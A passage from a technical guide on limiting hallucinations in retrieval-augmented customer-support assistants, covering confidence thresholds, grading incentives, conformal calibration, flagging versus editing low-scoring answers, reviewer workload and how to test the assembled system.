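points. This is zero when p = k/(k + 1) and positive above that, so the system should deliver an answer when its chance of being correct is at least k/(k + 1). The cut-off is 50% if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains (k = 1), 80% if it costs four times as much, and 90% if it costs nine times as much.

Suppose a correct answer saves the dishwasher maker a €5 phone call, and a wrong one costs it €20 in wasted engineer visits and annoyed customers. If the assistant gives no answer, the customer phones, as they would have done without it. Then k is 4, and the assistant should deliver only answers that are at least 80% likely to be right. If some customers give up instead of phoning, a missing answer also has a cost. If that cost is c times the saving from a correct answer, the cut-off becomes (k − c)/(k + 1), or 70% when k is 4 and c is 0.5.

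Using a single k for the whole system is crude because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong answer about the colour of a spare part is a nuisance, while one about wiring could injure someone. The operator can set a higher k, and so a higher threshold, for questions about wiring.

The operator also has to convert the support score into the p used in the rule, and can do this by counting how many labelled answers with scores between, say, 0.6 and 0.7 were right. If 75% were, then at k = 4 the system should withhold answers in that range. The count has to cover answers near the threshold, because the average over all delivered answers can be high even when the lowest-scoring ones are often wrong. For example, if 900 answers are right 98% of the time and the 100 lowest-scoring answers are right only 60% of the time, the average is still 94%.

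### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) popularised the penalty rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They propose that test questions should state a confidence target t, that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, and that "I don't know" should score zero. A target of 80% gives a penalty of 4, the same as k = 4 above. (The preprint lists the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Penalising errors is an older idea. Several national exams have used it, and in 1970 Chow analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining to decide.

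Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the rule, this makes both k and the cut-off zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit at most, and might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up details.

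Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses when uncertain has an advantage over one that declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why made-up answers persist through the later stages of training, which are partly meant to remove them. The errors start in the first stage, when the model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong after this stage, even if every date in the data is correct. Giving the model a search tool doesn't change the incentive, because a guess still scores better than a refusal when the search finds nothing useful.

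The mathematics of the incentive is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of the problem the incentive explains, because the team did not train one model under each kind of grading and compare the two.

The incentive also affects an operator who is choosing a model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. An operator choosing by accuracy would pick o4-mini and get nearly four times as many wrong answers. At k = 1, o4-mini scores −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

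Kalai and colleagues tested whether an operator could write the penalty into the prompt and leave the decision to the model. They used the same questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their prompts offered partial credit for declining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. The models generally declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models were answering from memory and may judge better when given text that contains the answer, but the result is a good reason to keep a separate check.

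A simple consistency check did help. The team had each model answer twice, asked it whether the two answers agreed, and counted the question as declined if they didn't. For GPT-5 with no penalty mentioned, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. This change would lower the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard by seven points but raise it under the penalty rule for any k above about 0.23.

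### The same filter on two systems

Whether a filter is worth using depends heavily on how often the model is wrong without it. For example, a filter might screen 1,000 answers, catching 77.7% of the wrong ones and passing 90.7% of the right ones. These are HalluGuard's rates for judging whether single claims in RAGTruth are supported, and the example assumes they also hold for judging whether whole answers are true.

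| | 10% wrong at the start | 2% wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld | 78 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers withheld | 84 of 900 | 91 of 980 |
| Coverage | 84% | 89% |
| Delivered error rate | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Right answers among those withheld | 52% | 85% |
| Points at k = 4, no filter | 500 | 900 |
| Points at k = 4, with filter | 727 | 871 |

The filter cuts the error rate to about a quarter of its original level in both systems, so a vendor could describe the two results in the same words. But in the system that starts with 2% wrong answers, the filter withholds 91 right answers to stop 16 wrong ones, so at k = 4 the operator would be better off without it.

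The filter is worth using when k times the number of wrong answers it withholds exceeds the number of right answers it withholds. If 10% of answers are wrong before filtering, k must exceed 83.7/77.7, or about 1.1. If 2% are wrong, k must exceed 91.1/15.5, or about 5.9. With k at 4, this filter is worth using only while more than about 2.9% of answers are wrong before filtering.

The k/(k + 1) rule leads to the same conclusion more quickly. At k = 4, an answer should be delivered if it is at least 80% likely to be right. Only 52% of the less accurate system's withheld answers were right, so it was correct to withhold them as a group. For the more accurate system the figure was 85%, which means the withheld answers, as a group, should have been delivered. An operator can run this check on a live system by labelling only the withheld answers.

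A filter can therefore go from useful to harmful because another part of the system improved. If the dishwasher maker tidies its documents and the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 2%, the old threshold starts to lose points. The right response is usually to lower the threshold rather than remove the filter. Suppose a lower threshold catches only half of the wrong answers but withholds 1% of the right ones. At the 2% error rate, it stops ten of each and scores about 930 points, compared with 900 for no filter.

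The example's assumptions favor the filter in two ways. A wrong answer that an outdated document supports would pass the check, so the real catch rate for factual errors is probably below 77.7%. If one low-scoring claim were enough to withhold an answer, the filter would also block many more correct long answers.

### Conformal calibration

Instead of reading a threshold off a curve, an operator can name a target, such as 90% of responses free of false claims, and calculate the threshold that meets it. Statisticians call the technique conformal prediction. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the filtering of individual claims. Their system splits an answer into claims, scores each one, deletes those that score too low, and merges the rest into a shorter answer. To set the threshold, the operator goes through these steps:

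1. Collect n questions with the model's answers, score every claim, and have people mark each claim true or false.
2. For each answer, find the false claim with the highest score. That score is the answer's calibration score, since a threshold any lower would let the false claim through. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible calibration score.
3. Sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the share of failures the operator will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. This score, a quantile of the sample, becomes the threshold.
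4. For each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose there are nine labelled answers and the target is 80%. Four answers have no false claims. The highest-scoring false claim in each of the other five scores 0.12, 0.31, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.81. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and with the four answers without false claims ranked first, the eighth score is 0.58. With that threshold, only the answer whose false claim scored 0.81 would still contain an error.

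The method works because, if the next question comes from the same source as the nine, its calibration score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten possible places in the order. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of falling no higher than eighth place, in which case every claim the system keeps is true. In general, Mohri and Hashimoto prove that the probability of a response with no false claims is at least 1 − α. It is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two calibration scores are equal and merging the claims neither adds nor removes any.

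The proof doesn't depend on how good the claim scores are, so the guarantee would hold even if they were random. But the threshold would then have to be so high that few claims survived. The guarantee limits errors but doesn't ensure that the responses are useful.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that an operator can easily break. The calibration questions and the future ones have to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix and their order doesn't matter. A new product, a rewritten manual or a different model can break this assumption, and the operator should then recalibrate. The labels have to be correct by the standard the operator wants to guarantee. The guaranteed probability is an average over all questions, so a system could meet a 90% target while failing on most questions about one topic, such as wiring.

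The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections, then split each set in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of responses without false claims was very close to the target on average, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 responses, but an operator who calibrates once on 25 answers shouldn't expect to hit the target exactly.

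GPT-4 invented a lot in short biographies. The system kept around half of the claims in them, and the share of responses without a false claim rose from between 25% and 30% to about 80%. It reduced one paragraph about Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, which had included details of his party and his historical research, to his dates of birth and death, his nationality, and the fact that he was a political activist from Bessarabia. On Natural Questions, the system removed a quarter of the claims, and the share of responses without a false claim rose by about 15 points. On mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount, and the system deleted only about a tenth of the steps.

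GPT-4 answered from memory in these tests. The best way to score a claim was to sample five more answers and count how many contained it, which suits answers from memory better than answers based on supplied text.

### When an empty response counts as a success

Feng and colleagues brought conformal calibration to retrieval-augmented generation in 2025 with a method called Conformal-RAG. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe its claim score, which uses embedding similarity:

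claim score = max over passages ( similarity of question and passage × similarity of claim and passage ),

with negative values set to zero. A claim scores high if some passage is close to both the question and the claim. The weakness of similarity scores for wrong names and numbers is expensive in conformal calibration, because a false claim with a high score pushes up the threshold for every other claim.

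Rehman and Yeh tested the method on systems that search up to three times per question, using the results of one search to word the next. They ran 60 questions from each of three public datasets through Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. In each of 100 random splits, they used 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. The model that wrote the answers also split them into claims and labelled each claim as supported or not, so its labelling errors affect both the thresholds and the results.

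Without a filter, 56–76% of responses had every claim supported, depending on the model and the collection. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96–97%, but kept only 4–31% of the claims and left only 10–51% of responses with any content. With a 90% target, 32–78% of responses still had content.

The small calibration sets partly explain the losses. With 30 cases and a 95% target, the position in the sorted list is ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈29.45⌉ = 30, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. The worst response in the sample therefore determines how much the system deletes from every future answer, and one mislabelled claim can ruin the threshold. The chance that a new response scores at or below the highest of 30 is 30/31, or 96.8%, which is very near what the study observed. With a 95% target, an operator needs at least 39 labelled cases for the threshold to fall below the highest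 score. With 200 cases, the threshold is the 191st score in the list, so a few odd responses matter less.

A bigger problem is that a response with no claims left counts as fully supported. Suppose that 10 of every 100 responses still have content and reach users, and that 4 of those 10 contain an unsupported claim. The reported success rate is 96% because the 90 empty responses count as successes, but 40% of the delivered responses contain an unsupported claim.

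GPT-4o-mini came close to this on Natural Questions. At the 95% target, 96.4% of its responses counted as fully supported and 9.7% had any content. The 3.6% that failed make up about 37% of the 9.7% that users would have seen. Rehman and Yeh report a lower failure rate, 28%, probably because they averaged the rates of the 100 splits. A typical split delivered only about three responses, and such an average gives a split that delivered a single good response the same weight as one that delivered six responses.

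They acknowledge the problem and publish the rates for non-empty responses at every target, which show how well the filter worked. It hardly worked for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut coverage, the share of responses with content, from 65% to 10%, but the fully supported share of those responses rose only from 70% to 72%. The risk–coverage curve is nearly flat, as it would be for random scores, and the system met its target by returning more empty responses. The same model and scoring method did much better on TriviaQA, where the fully supported share of non-empty responses rose from 81% to 95% while coverage fell from 93% to 48%.

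In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) repeated the experiment with systems in which the model decides after each search whether to search again. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a current model, GPT-6 Luna, again with 60 questions per collection and 30 for calibration. At the 95% target, between 17% and 60% of responses had content, and 89% to 96% of those were fully supported. The study wasn't designed to compare ways of searching, so the model's control over the search may explain little of the improvement.

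The table gives GPT-6 Luna's curves for two collections and the points each target would earn per 100 questions at k = 4. The points are calculated from the published rates, counting every response with an unsupported claim as wrong.

| Target | Natural Questions: coverage | Unsupported claim in delivered responses | Points | TriviaQA: coverage | Unsupported claim in delivered responses | Points |
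|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 35% | −73 | 100% | 15% | 27 |
| 80% | 79% | 22% | −8 | 98% | 14% | 28 |
| 85% | 63% | 18% | 7 | 85% | 12% | 32 |
| 90% | 51% | 15% | 12 | 74% | 11% | 35 |
| 92.5% | 36% | 14% | 11 | 65% | 8% | 39 |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 8 | 51% | 4% | 40 |

For an operator with k = 4, the 90% target scores best of these on Natural Questions and the 95% target scores best on TriviaQA, although 60 questions are too few to separate neighbouring scores. A stricter target can easily serve users worse. On Natural Questions, raising the target from 90% to 95% withholds two thirds of the remaining answers and lowers the failure rate among delivered responses from 15% to 11%.

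The points still make the strict targets look better than they are, because a shortened response counts as a full answer. On Natural Questions at the 95% target, the non-empty responses had lost more than a third of their claims, and the deleted claims may have included the one the user asked for.

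## Flagging, editing or withholding a low-scoring answer

The threshold calculation assumed that the system withholds every answer that scores too low. Withholding them all is often wasteful, because one wrong claim can lower the score of an otherwise correct answer. In the D40 answer scored earlier, only one of the five claims was wrong, the one that gave the maximum wait for an engineer as two working days instead of five.

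The operator has at least seven ways to handle this answer.

| Action | What the customer receives | Error that can remain | Useful content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a general warning | All five claims and a line saying that AI answers may contain mistakes | The two-day visit | None, unless the customer now doubts the other four claims |
| Mark the claim | All five claims, with the two-day visit highlighted | The two-day visit, if the customer ignores the mark | None, if the mark is on the right claim |
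| Delete the claim | Four claims | Any bad claim that the scorer passed | How soon an engineer comes |
| Rewrite the claim and score it again | Five claims, ideally with "five working days" | A new mistake that the scorer passes | Little, if the rewrite works |
| Generate a new answer | A different text | The same error, or a new one where the old answer was right | Any good claim that the new answer leaves out |
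| Withhold everything | A refusal | None | All four good claims |
| Send it to a person | A checked answer, minutes or hours later | The person's own mistakes | The quick reply |

Rewriting suits this answer because the passages contain the correct figure. If they contained nothing about repair times, the model would have no figure to correct the claim with, and deletion would be safer. If the customer had asked only how soon an engineer could come, deletion would leave four correct statements that don't answer the question, so the system should refuse or pass the question to a person.

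### Flags depend on the reader

A flag helps only if readers act on it. The earlier filter caught 78 of 100 wrong answers and 84 of 900 right ones. If it only flagged them, and readers rejected a fifth of the flagged answers and believed everything else, they would reject about 16 wrong answers and 17 right ones. They would still believe the other 84 wrong answers. To be useful, a flag has to make readers reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

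*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. Most came with a signal of high or low confidence, which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with a low-confidence signal averaged 3.62 and those with a high-confidence signal 3.77, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The signal's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The accuracy of the underlying score limits how useful such a signal can be.

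The same team interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that came from the source, and one assumed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. An operator can avoid this confusion by writing "We couldn't find this in our documents" instead of "30% confident".

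The experiment measured opinions, whereas Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured decisions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, chosen so that about half of it was good, and answered again. On the logic questions, a one-sentence reminder to verify the advice made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Highlighting words to which the model had assigned low probability led people to reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more good advice. On the bean task, neither measure helped people tell good advice from bad, and highlighting made them less willing to adopt good advice in full. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

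These tasks involved no documents, and a word's probability does not reliably show whether a passage supports it, so marks from a good support scorer might work better. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a general warning made people better at detecting invented content without significantly changing how truthful they found genuine content. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) tested tailored warnings in a retrieval-augmented system. When the output contained a low level of hallucination, readers who saw the warnings answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for readers who did not. At a high level of hallucination, the figures were 81% and 56%. Both groups answered every question correctly when the output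 had no hallucinations. These gains are far larger than those in the other experiments, so they need replicating before an operator relies on them.

A warning can also change what people think of a system without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) compared a plain interface for questions about research papers with one that linked claims to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with the links, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result among 2,610 people who discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to agree with them. That study tested flattery, not factual errors, but its result is a reason to measure readers' decisions as well as their trust.

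### Showing doubtful text or hiding it

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared marking and editing directly. They asked 148 people at their company to act as journalists and read AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about its subject was correct, and could open a Wikipedia link to check.

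| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| Right facts highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 56% |

Readers did significantly better when the researchers removed the wrong facts or made them vague than when they highlighted them. Readers did worse with highlighting than with the unchanged text, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the drop in link use. The test also favours editing because people had labelled every fact in advance, so the edits removed only wrong facts, whereas a real scorer would remove some right ones too.

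Readers may not check a flag even when citations and explanations appear beside it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the source-clicking rate was 64% in a think-aloud study but only 26% in an online experiment, which is probably closer to how customers behave. *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) found that colouring every phrase by its factuality score made answers easier to check, and that showing scores raised trust, which helps only if the scores are accurate. *HoT* (2025), which highlights the facts an answer relies on, raises the concern that such highlights may persuade readers to accept wrong answers.

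In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who couldn't check an answer themselves were worse at spotting wrong ones when they saw the model's reasoning or its defence of the answer. Explanations that gave reasons both for and against the answer produced the least false trust. An operator explaining a flag should therefore show both the passage that conflicts with the claim and any passage that supports it.

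Flags are a better fit for staff who have the time, the documents and a reason to check than for customers who want a quick answer.

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting claims

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (August 2026) compares three ways to edit an answer. A detector first flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers in RAGTruth. According to the human labels, 740 of these contained unsupported text and 176 did not. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers, so these were not edited.

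A program split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, then estimated the probability that the source supported each one, and 3,014 claims scored below the threshold of 0.5. The researchers handled these claims in three ways:

- Deletion removes the claim.
- Replacement substitutes the source fragment that overlaps most with the claim. If the fragment fails a check, the system deletes the claim.
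- Rewriting asks a smaller model to correct the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the system tries replacement and then deletion.

The check rejects new text that contains a number, date or name missing from the source, and Qwen scores the text again. The system accepted rewrites for only 913 of the 3,014 claims, replaced 459 with source text and deleted the remaining 1,642.

One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year sentence but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

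Three models from different families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) then judged every version against its source. The table shows how much each kind of repair reduced the share of answers the models judged to contain unsupported text. Some figures for replacement are calculated from other published results.

| Repair | Claims kept | Text kept | Drop according to Qwen | Drop according to Llama | Drop according to Gemma |
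|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 62% | 64% | 39 points | 26 points | 4 points |
| Replacement | 72% | 75% | 32 points | 22 points | 3 points |
| Rewriting | 79% | 80% | 28 points | 21 points | 2 points |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, and they still faulted more answers when a repair kept more text. The difference between replacement and rewriting was small for Llama and could be chance.

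The sizes of the drops are much less reliable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 between pairs of judges. On the original answers, agreement with the human labels was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. Gemma judged 98% of the answers that people had labelled clean to be faulty, and even Qwen judged 74% of them faulty. The same Qwen model also scored the claims for repair, so the larger drops it measured may partly reflect agreement with its own earlier decisions.

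The human labels are a better guide to what deletion achieved. The researchers could match 6,921 claims to these labels, and 1,206 of those claims were unsupported. The scorer sent 1,035 of the unsupported claims (86%) to repair, so deletion removed most of them. But the scorer also sent 1,549 supported claims to repair. It triggered edits in 83.5% of the clean answers, and deletion removed about a quarter of the text in the clean group.

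Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would have avoided much of this damage, keeping 451 more supported claims while missing 83 more unsupported ones. Using a single threshold for all tasks also removed a larger share of claims from answers to questions, where half scored below 0.5, than from summaries, where a third did.

The study did not measure whether the edited answers were complete, helpful or easy to read, so it can't show which version readers would prefer.

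### Edits that make an answer worse

Deleting a claim can change the meaning of the text around it. Suppose the assistant tells a customer to clear a blocked pump by switching off the power at the wall, taking out the filter and then lifting the pump cover. If the search missed the page with the power warning, the scorer will rate the first step as unsupported. Deleting that step could lead the customer to reach into the machine while the power is still on.

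Scoring the shortened answer again wouldn't show that a deletion had made it misleading, because the passages support everything that remains. A statistical guarantee on claim deletion wouldn't show this either, since it covers the remaining claims but not how readers will interpret them. It is safer to withhold a whole set of instructions if any step fails the check, and to keep exceptions and conditions attached to the claims they limit.

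When the system deletes text, it should mark the gap. Before their main experiment, Do and Geyer interviewed six people about how to mark deleted text, and most preferred a short "[..]" to a longer notice or no sign. A support assistant could instead write, "I couldn't confirm how soon an engineer can come."

Replacing a claim with a sentence from the source can produce text that is supported but makes no sense. In one RAGTruth answer, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a source sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The study's retention measure counted this as retained content.

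Rewriting has a more serious weakness when the source itself is wrong. If the model correctly says that the D40's registration offer has ended, but the sentence scores low because the brochure is old, the rewriter will change the sentence to say that registration adds two years. The new sentence is false, but it passes.

Each additional rewrite is also another chance for an unsupported claim to pass the check. HalluGuard, one of the support scorers described earlier, passed 22% of the unsupported claims in its RAGTruth test. If a system made three rewrites, all unsupported, and the scorer's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 53% (1 − 0.777³). Generating whole new answers until one passes carries the same risk. An operator can limit this risk by allowing only one retry and using a different scorer for the final check.

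A rewriter can also pass the check by making the answer vague. Vague wording gave the best results in the experiment by Do and Geyer, where one example changes a move "to Paris in 1950" to one "to another country in the 1950s". However, they reviewed and corrected the vague versions by hand, and they advise against much vagueness where people need precise information for health decisions. For the D40, "An engineer will come soon" is hard to call wrong, but it doesn't help a customer who has to take a day off work.

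### Text that appears before the check ends

Chat services often stream answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. A support check on the whole answer can't finish until the answer is complete, so the customer may have read a wrong claim, copied it or closed the window before the service can remove it.

Suppose the model starts writing after half a second and then produces five sentences, one per second. Checking the whole answer takes one second, and checking a single sentence takes 0.3 seconds. These times are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

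| Delivery | First text appears | Last text appears | Unchecked text reaches the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream, then check | 0.5 s | 5.5 s | Yes, and the check ends at 6.5 s |
| Hold back the whole answer | 6.5 s | 6.5 s | No |
| Check each sentence, then show it | 1.8 s | 5.8 s | No |

Checking sentence by sentence adds little delay here because each check finishes before the next sentence is ready. If a slower judge checked sentences one at a time and needed two seconds for each, the last sentence would appear after 11.5 seconds. Running the checks in parallel would reduce that to 7.5 seconds, if the operator has enough computing capacity.

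If the system shows each sentence as soon as it passes screening, the scorer has to judge that sentence without the ones that follow. The system also can't withhold the whole answer if, say, the fourth sentence scores low, because the customer has already seen the first three. This is acceptable for a list of warranty terms, but for wiring instructions the operator should hold back the whole answer until it has been scored and show a progress message in the meantime.

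### Wording a refusal

NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* describes a shop assistant that withholds answers scoring below 0.7. The customer instead sees "I'm sorry, I am unable to help with this request" and an offer to connect them with another agent. In one example, a customer asks about returning nose rings. The shop's policy rules out free returns of earrings but doesn't mention nose rings, so the model's answer that they can't be returned scores 0.58 and is withheld. A person can then decide how the shop should handle nose ring returns.

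In another example, a customer asks for a phone number and the model replies that it can't provide one. This reply scores 0.45, so the system replaces it with another refusal. The replacement is less informative and is useful only because it leads to a handover to a person. An operator can prevent such replacements by letting the model's own refusals bypass the support check. NVIDIA publishes no measurements of how the assistant performed.

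A refusal can also offer something else. Do and Geyer summarise a 2024 experiment by Wester and colleagues in which people were less frustrated and more satisfied when the model declined one request but offered to discuss something related, compared with a plain refusal. For the D40 question, the assistant could write:

> I couldn't confirm how soon an engineer can visit. The warranty covers parts and labour for three years, and you can book a repair by phone or online. The booking team can give you a date.

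This message names the missing fact, keeps the supported ones and gives the customer a next step. It also avoids repeating the rejected claim. "I can't confirm that an engineer will come within two days" would still give the customer the wrong figure. Many withheld answers are correct, so a refusal shouldn't suggest that the information doesn't exist.

### How many flags people can check

Sending every low-scoring answer to a person soon creates a queue. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 participants five checks each to find errors in a long AI-written text. With ordinary confidence marks on sentences, participants took an average of 3.5 minutes per check and spent an average of 1.75 checks on text that contained no error. With a ranked list that also explained what might be wrong with each item, those averages fell to 2.7 minutes and 0.13 checks. Even with the list, participants'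 verdicts were right only 73% of the time (63% without it, a difference that could be due to chance), so human review doesn't remove every error either.

At that speed, few operators could review every flagged claim. Suppose an assistant gives 5,000 answers a day with five claims each, and its scorer flags 14.6% of claims, as HalluGuard did on RAGTruth. Reviewing the roughly 3,650 flags at 2.65 minutes each would take 27 people working six hours a day. At HalluGuard's accuracy, 59% of those flags would be false. Comparing a claim with a warranty page may take much less time than the web searches in the experiment, but even at 30 seconds per flag the operator would need five reviewers.

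An operator with two reviewers should send them only the flags where an error is likely and would do serious harm, and let the system delete or withhold the rest. Flags may still arrive faster than the reviewers can clear them, so the system also needs a fixed time limit after which the customer gets a refusal or a phone number.

The ranked list also narrowed what people read. One participant told Mei and colleagues there was "no way" they would check a sentence the system hadn't marked. Reviewers who see only flagged answers will never find the errors the scorer missed, so they should also spend some time checking a random sample of unflagged answers.

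## Testing the assembled system

The instruction, the scorer and the threshold affect one another. A strict instruction, for example, makes the model decline some of the questions on which a filter would have caught errors, which leaves the filter less to do. An operator should therefore also test the whole system, on its own documents, in four steps:

1. Collect three groups of questions: ones the documents answer, ones they don't, and ones for which the search returns a misleading passage.
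2. Run every question through four versions of the system: bare (search, but no restriction and no filter), with the context-only instruction, with the filter, and with both.
3. Grade every answer as right or wrong, including those the filter withheld. The graders shouldn't know which version wrote an answer or whether the customer would have seen it.
4. Compare the versions' error rates at the same coverage.

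### Collecting the questions

Customer enquiries are the best source for the first group, and someone who knows the product can supply the correct answers. For the third group, the operator can plant an edited page in a test copy of the collection, as Setiawan's study did, or leave in a page known to be out of date.

Enquiry logs also contain questions that the documents don't answer. An operator who needs more of these can have a model write them, or can make a question unanswerable by removing the page that answers it from the test copy, along with any other page that repeats the same facts. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that takes key phrases from a collection, looks for recent news about them, writes questions from the news and checks that the collection doesn't contain the answers. The program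 also writes five other kinds of request that a system shouldn't simply answer, such as questions with a false assumption or a missing detail.

For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built 300 unanswerable questions from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The systems could search only the pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, and the questions were about features from pages created later. The team then asked the models the same questions without any documents, because a model that often answers correctly has probably seen the later pages in training. A manufacturer could do the same with a product launched after a chosen date.

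Unanswerable test questions should resemble the answerable ones. Each unanswerable question in DeclineCraft starts with a familiar situation, such as riding a horse across the plains, and then asks about the newer item. For 71% of these questions, the search returned a passage that the generator had used to write the situation. That passage was relevant but lacked the answer. Without the opening situations, all ten models tested declined correctly more often. Questions on unrelated topics would be even easier to decline.

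A test with only answerable or only unanswerable questions can favour a useless system. Peng and colleagues compared three prompts on questions that need several facts. With the default prompt, the system responded acceptably to 62% of unanswerable questions and correctly answered 49% of answerable ones. The strictest prompt raised the first figure to 88% but lowered the second to 16%. The third prompt was the best of the three, with 86% and 44%.

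The test will contain a far higher proportion of unanswerable and misleading cases than real traffic does, so the operator should report results for each group separately. When calculating an overall error rate, the operator should weight the groups by their share of real questions.

### Comparing the four versions

If the filter only withholds answers, the model needs to run just twice, once with the instruction and once without. The scorer then scores both sets of saved answers, and the operator can try any threshold on them. A filter that rewrites answers needs further runs.

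Measures can overlap, so the gain from two together may be smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested four additions to a RAG system in all 16 combinations, on 24 questions about five long public documents. One addition checks whether an answer is complete and, if it isn't, searches again and rewrites it. This raised quality by 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but by only 0.27 when the system also searched the documents' tables of contents. This interaction was the only one of eleven to stand out, so it may be due to chance.

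Suppose 400 questions give the results below (the figures are invented).

| Version | Answers delivered | Wrong | Delivered error rate | Error rate at 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 392 | 59 | 15% | 15% |
| Instruction | 340 | 31 | 9% | 9% |
| Filter | 350 | 35 | 10% | 8% |
| Both | 300 | 18 | 6% | 6% |

The version with both measures delivers 300 answers, or 75% coverage. To match it, the operator raises the threshold of the filter-only version until 300 answers remain, of which 24 are wrong. The two versions without a filter have no scores to rank answers by, so the last column assumes that the operator withholds answers at random, which on average leaves the error rate unchanged. The filter alone looks worse than the instruction in the fourth column and better in the fifth because it was delivering more answers before the threshold was raised.

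### Three commercial systems

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial RAG systems in August 2026. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems.

The test used 1,000 short questions about public facts from a collection called SimpleQA-Verified. The team gathered one web page for each question and loaded the same 1,000 pages into every system. A check then showed that the pages did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The team kept these as "canaries", questions that a system restricted to its documents should decline.

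CustomGPT.ai's product ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's on GPT-5.4 and Google's on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 without documents was a baseline. Each system answered every question three times, for a total of 54 canary trials per system.

A small model sorted the replies into answers and refusals. Three judge models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash) then compared each answer with the reference answer, without being told which system had produced the answer, and the majority verdict counted. All three agreed on 98.9% of the answers.

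| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai | GPT-5.4 without documents |
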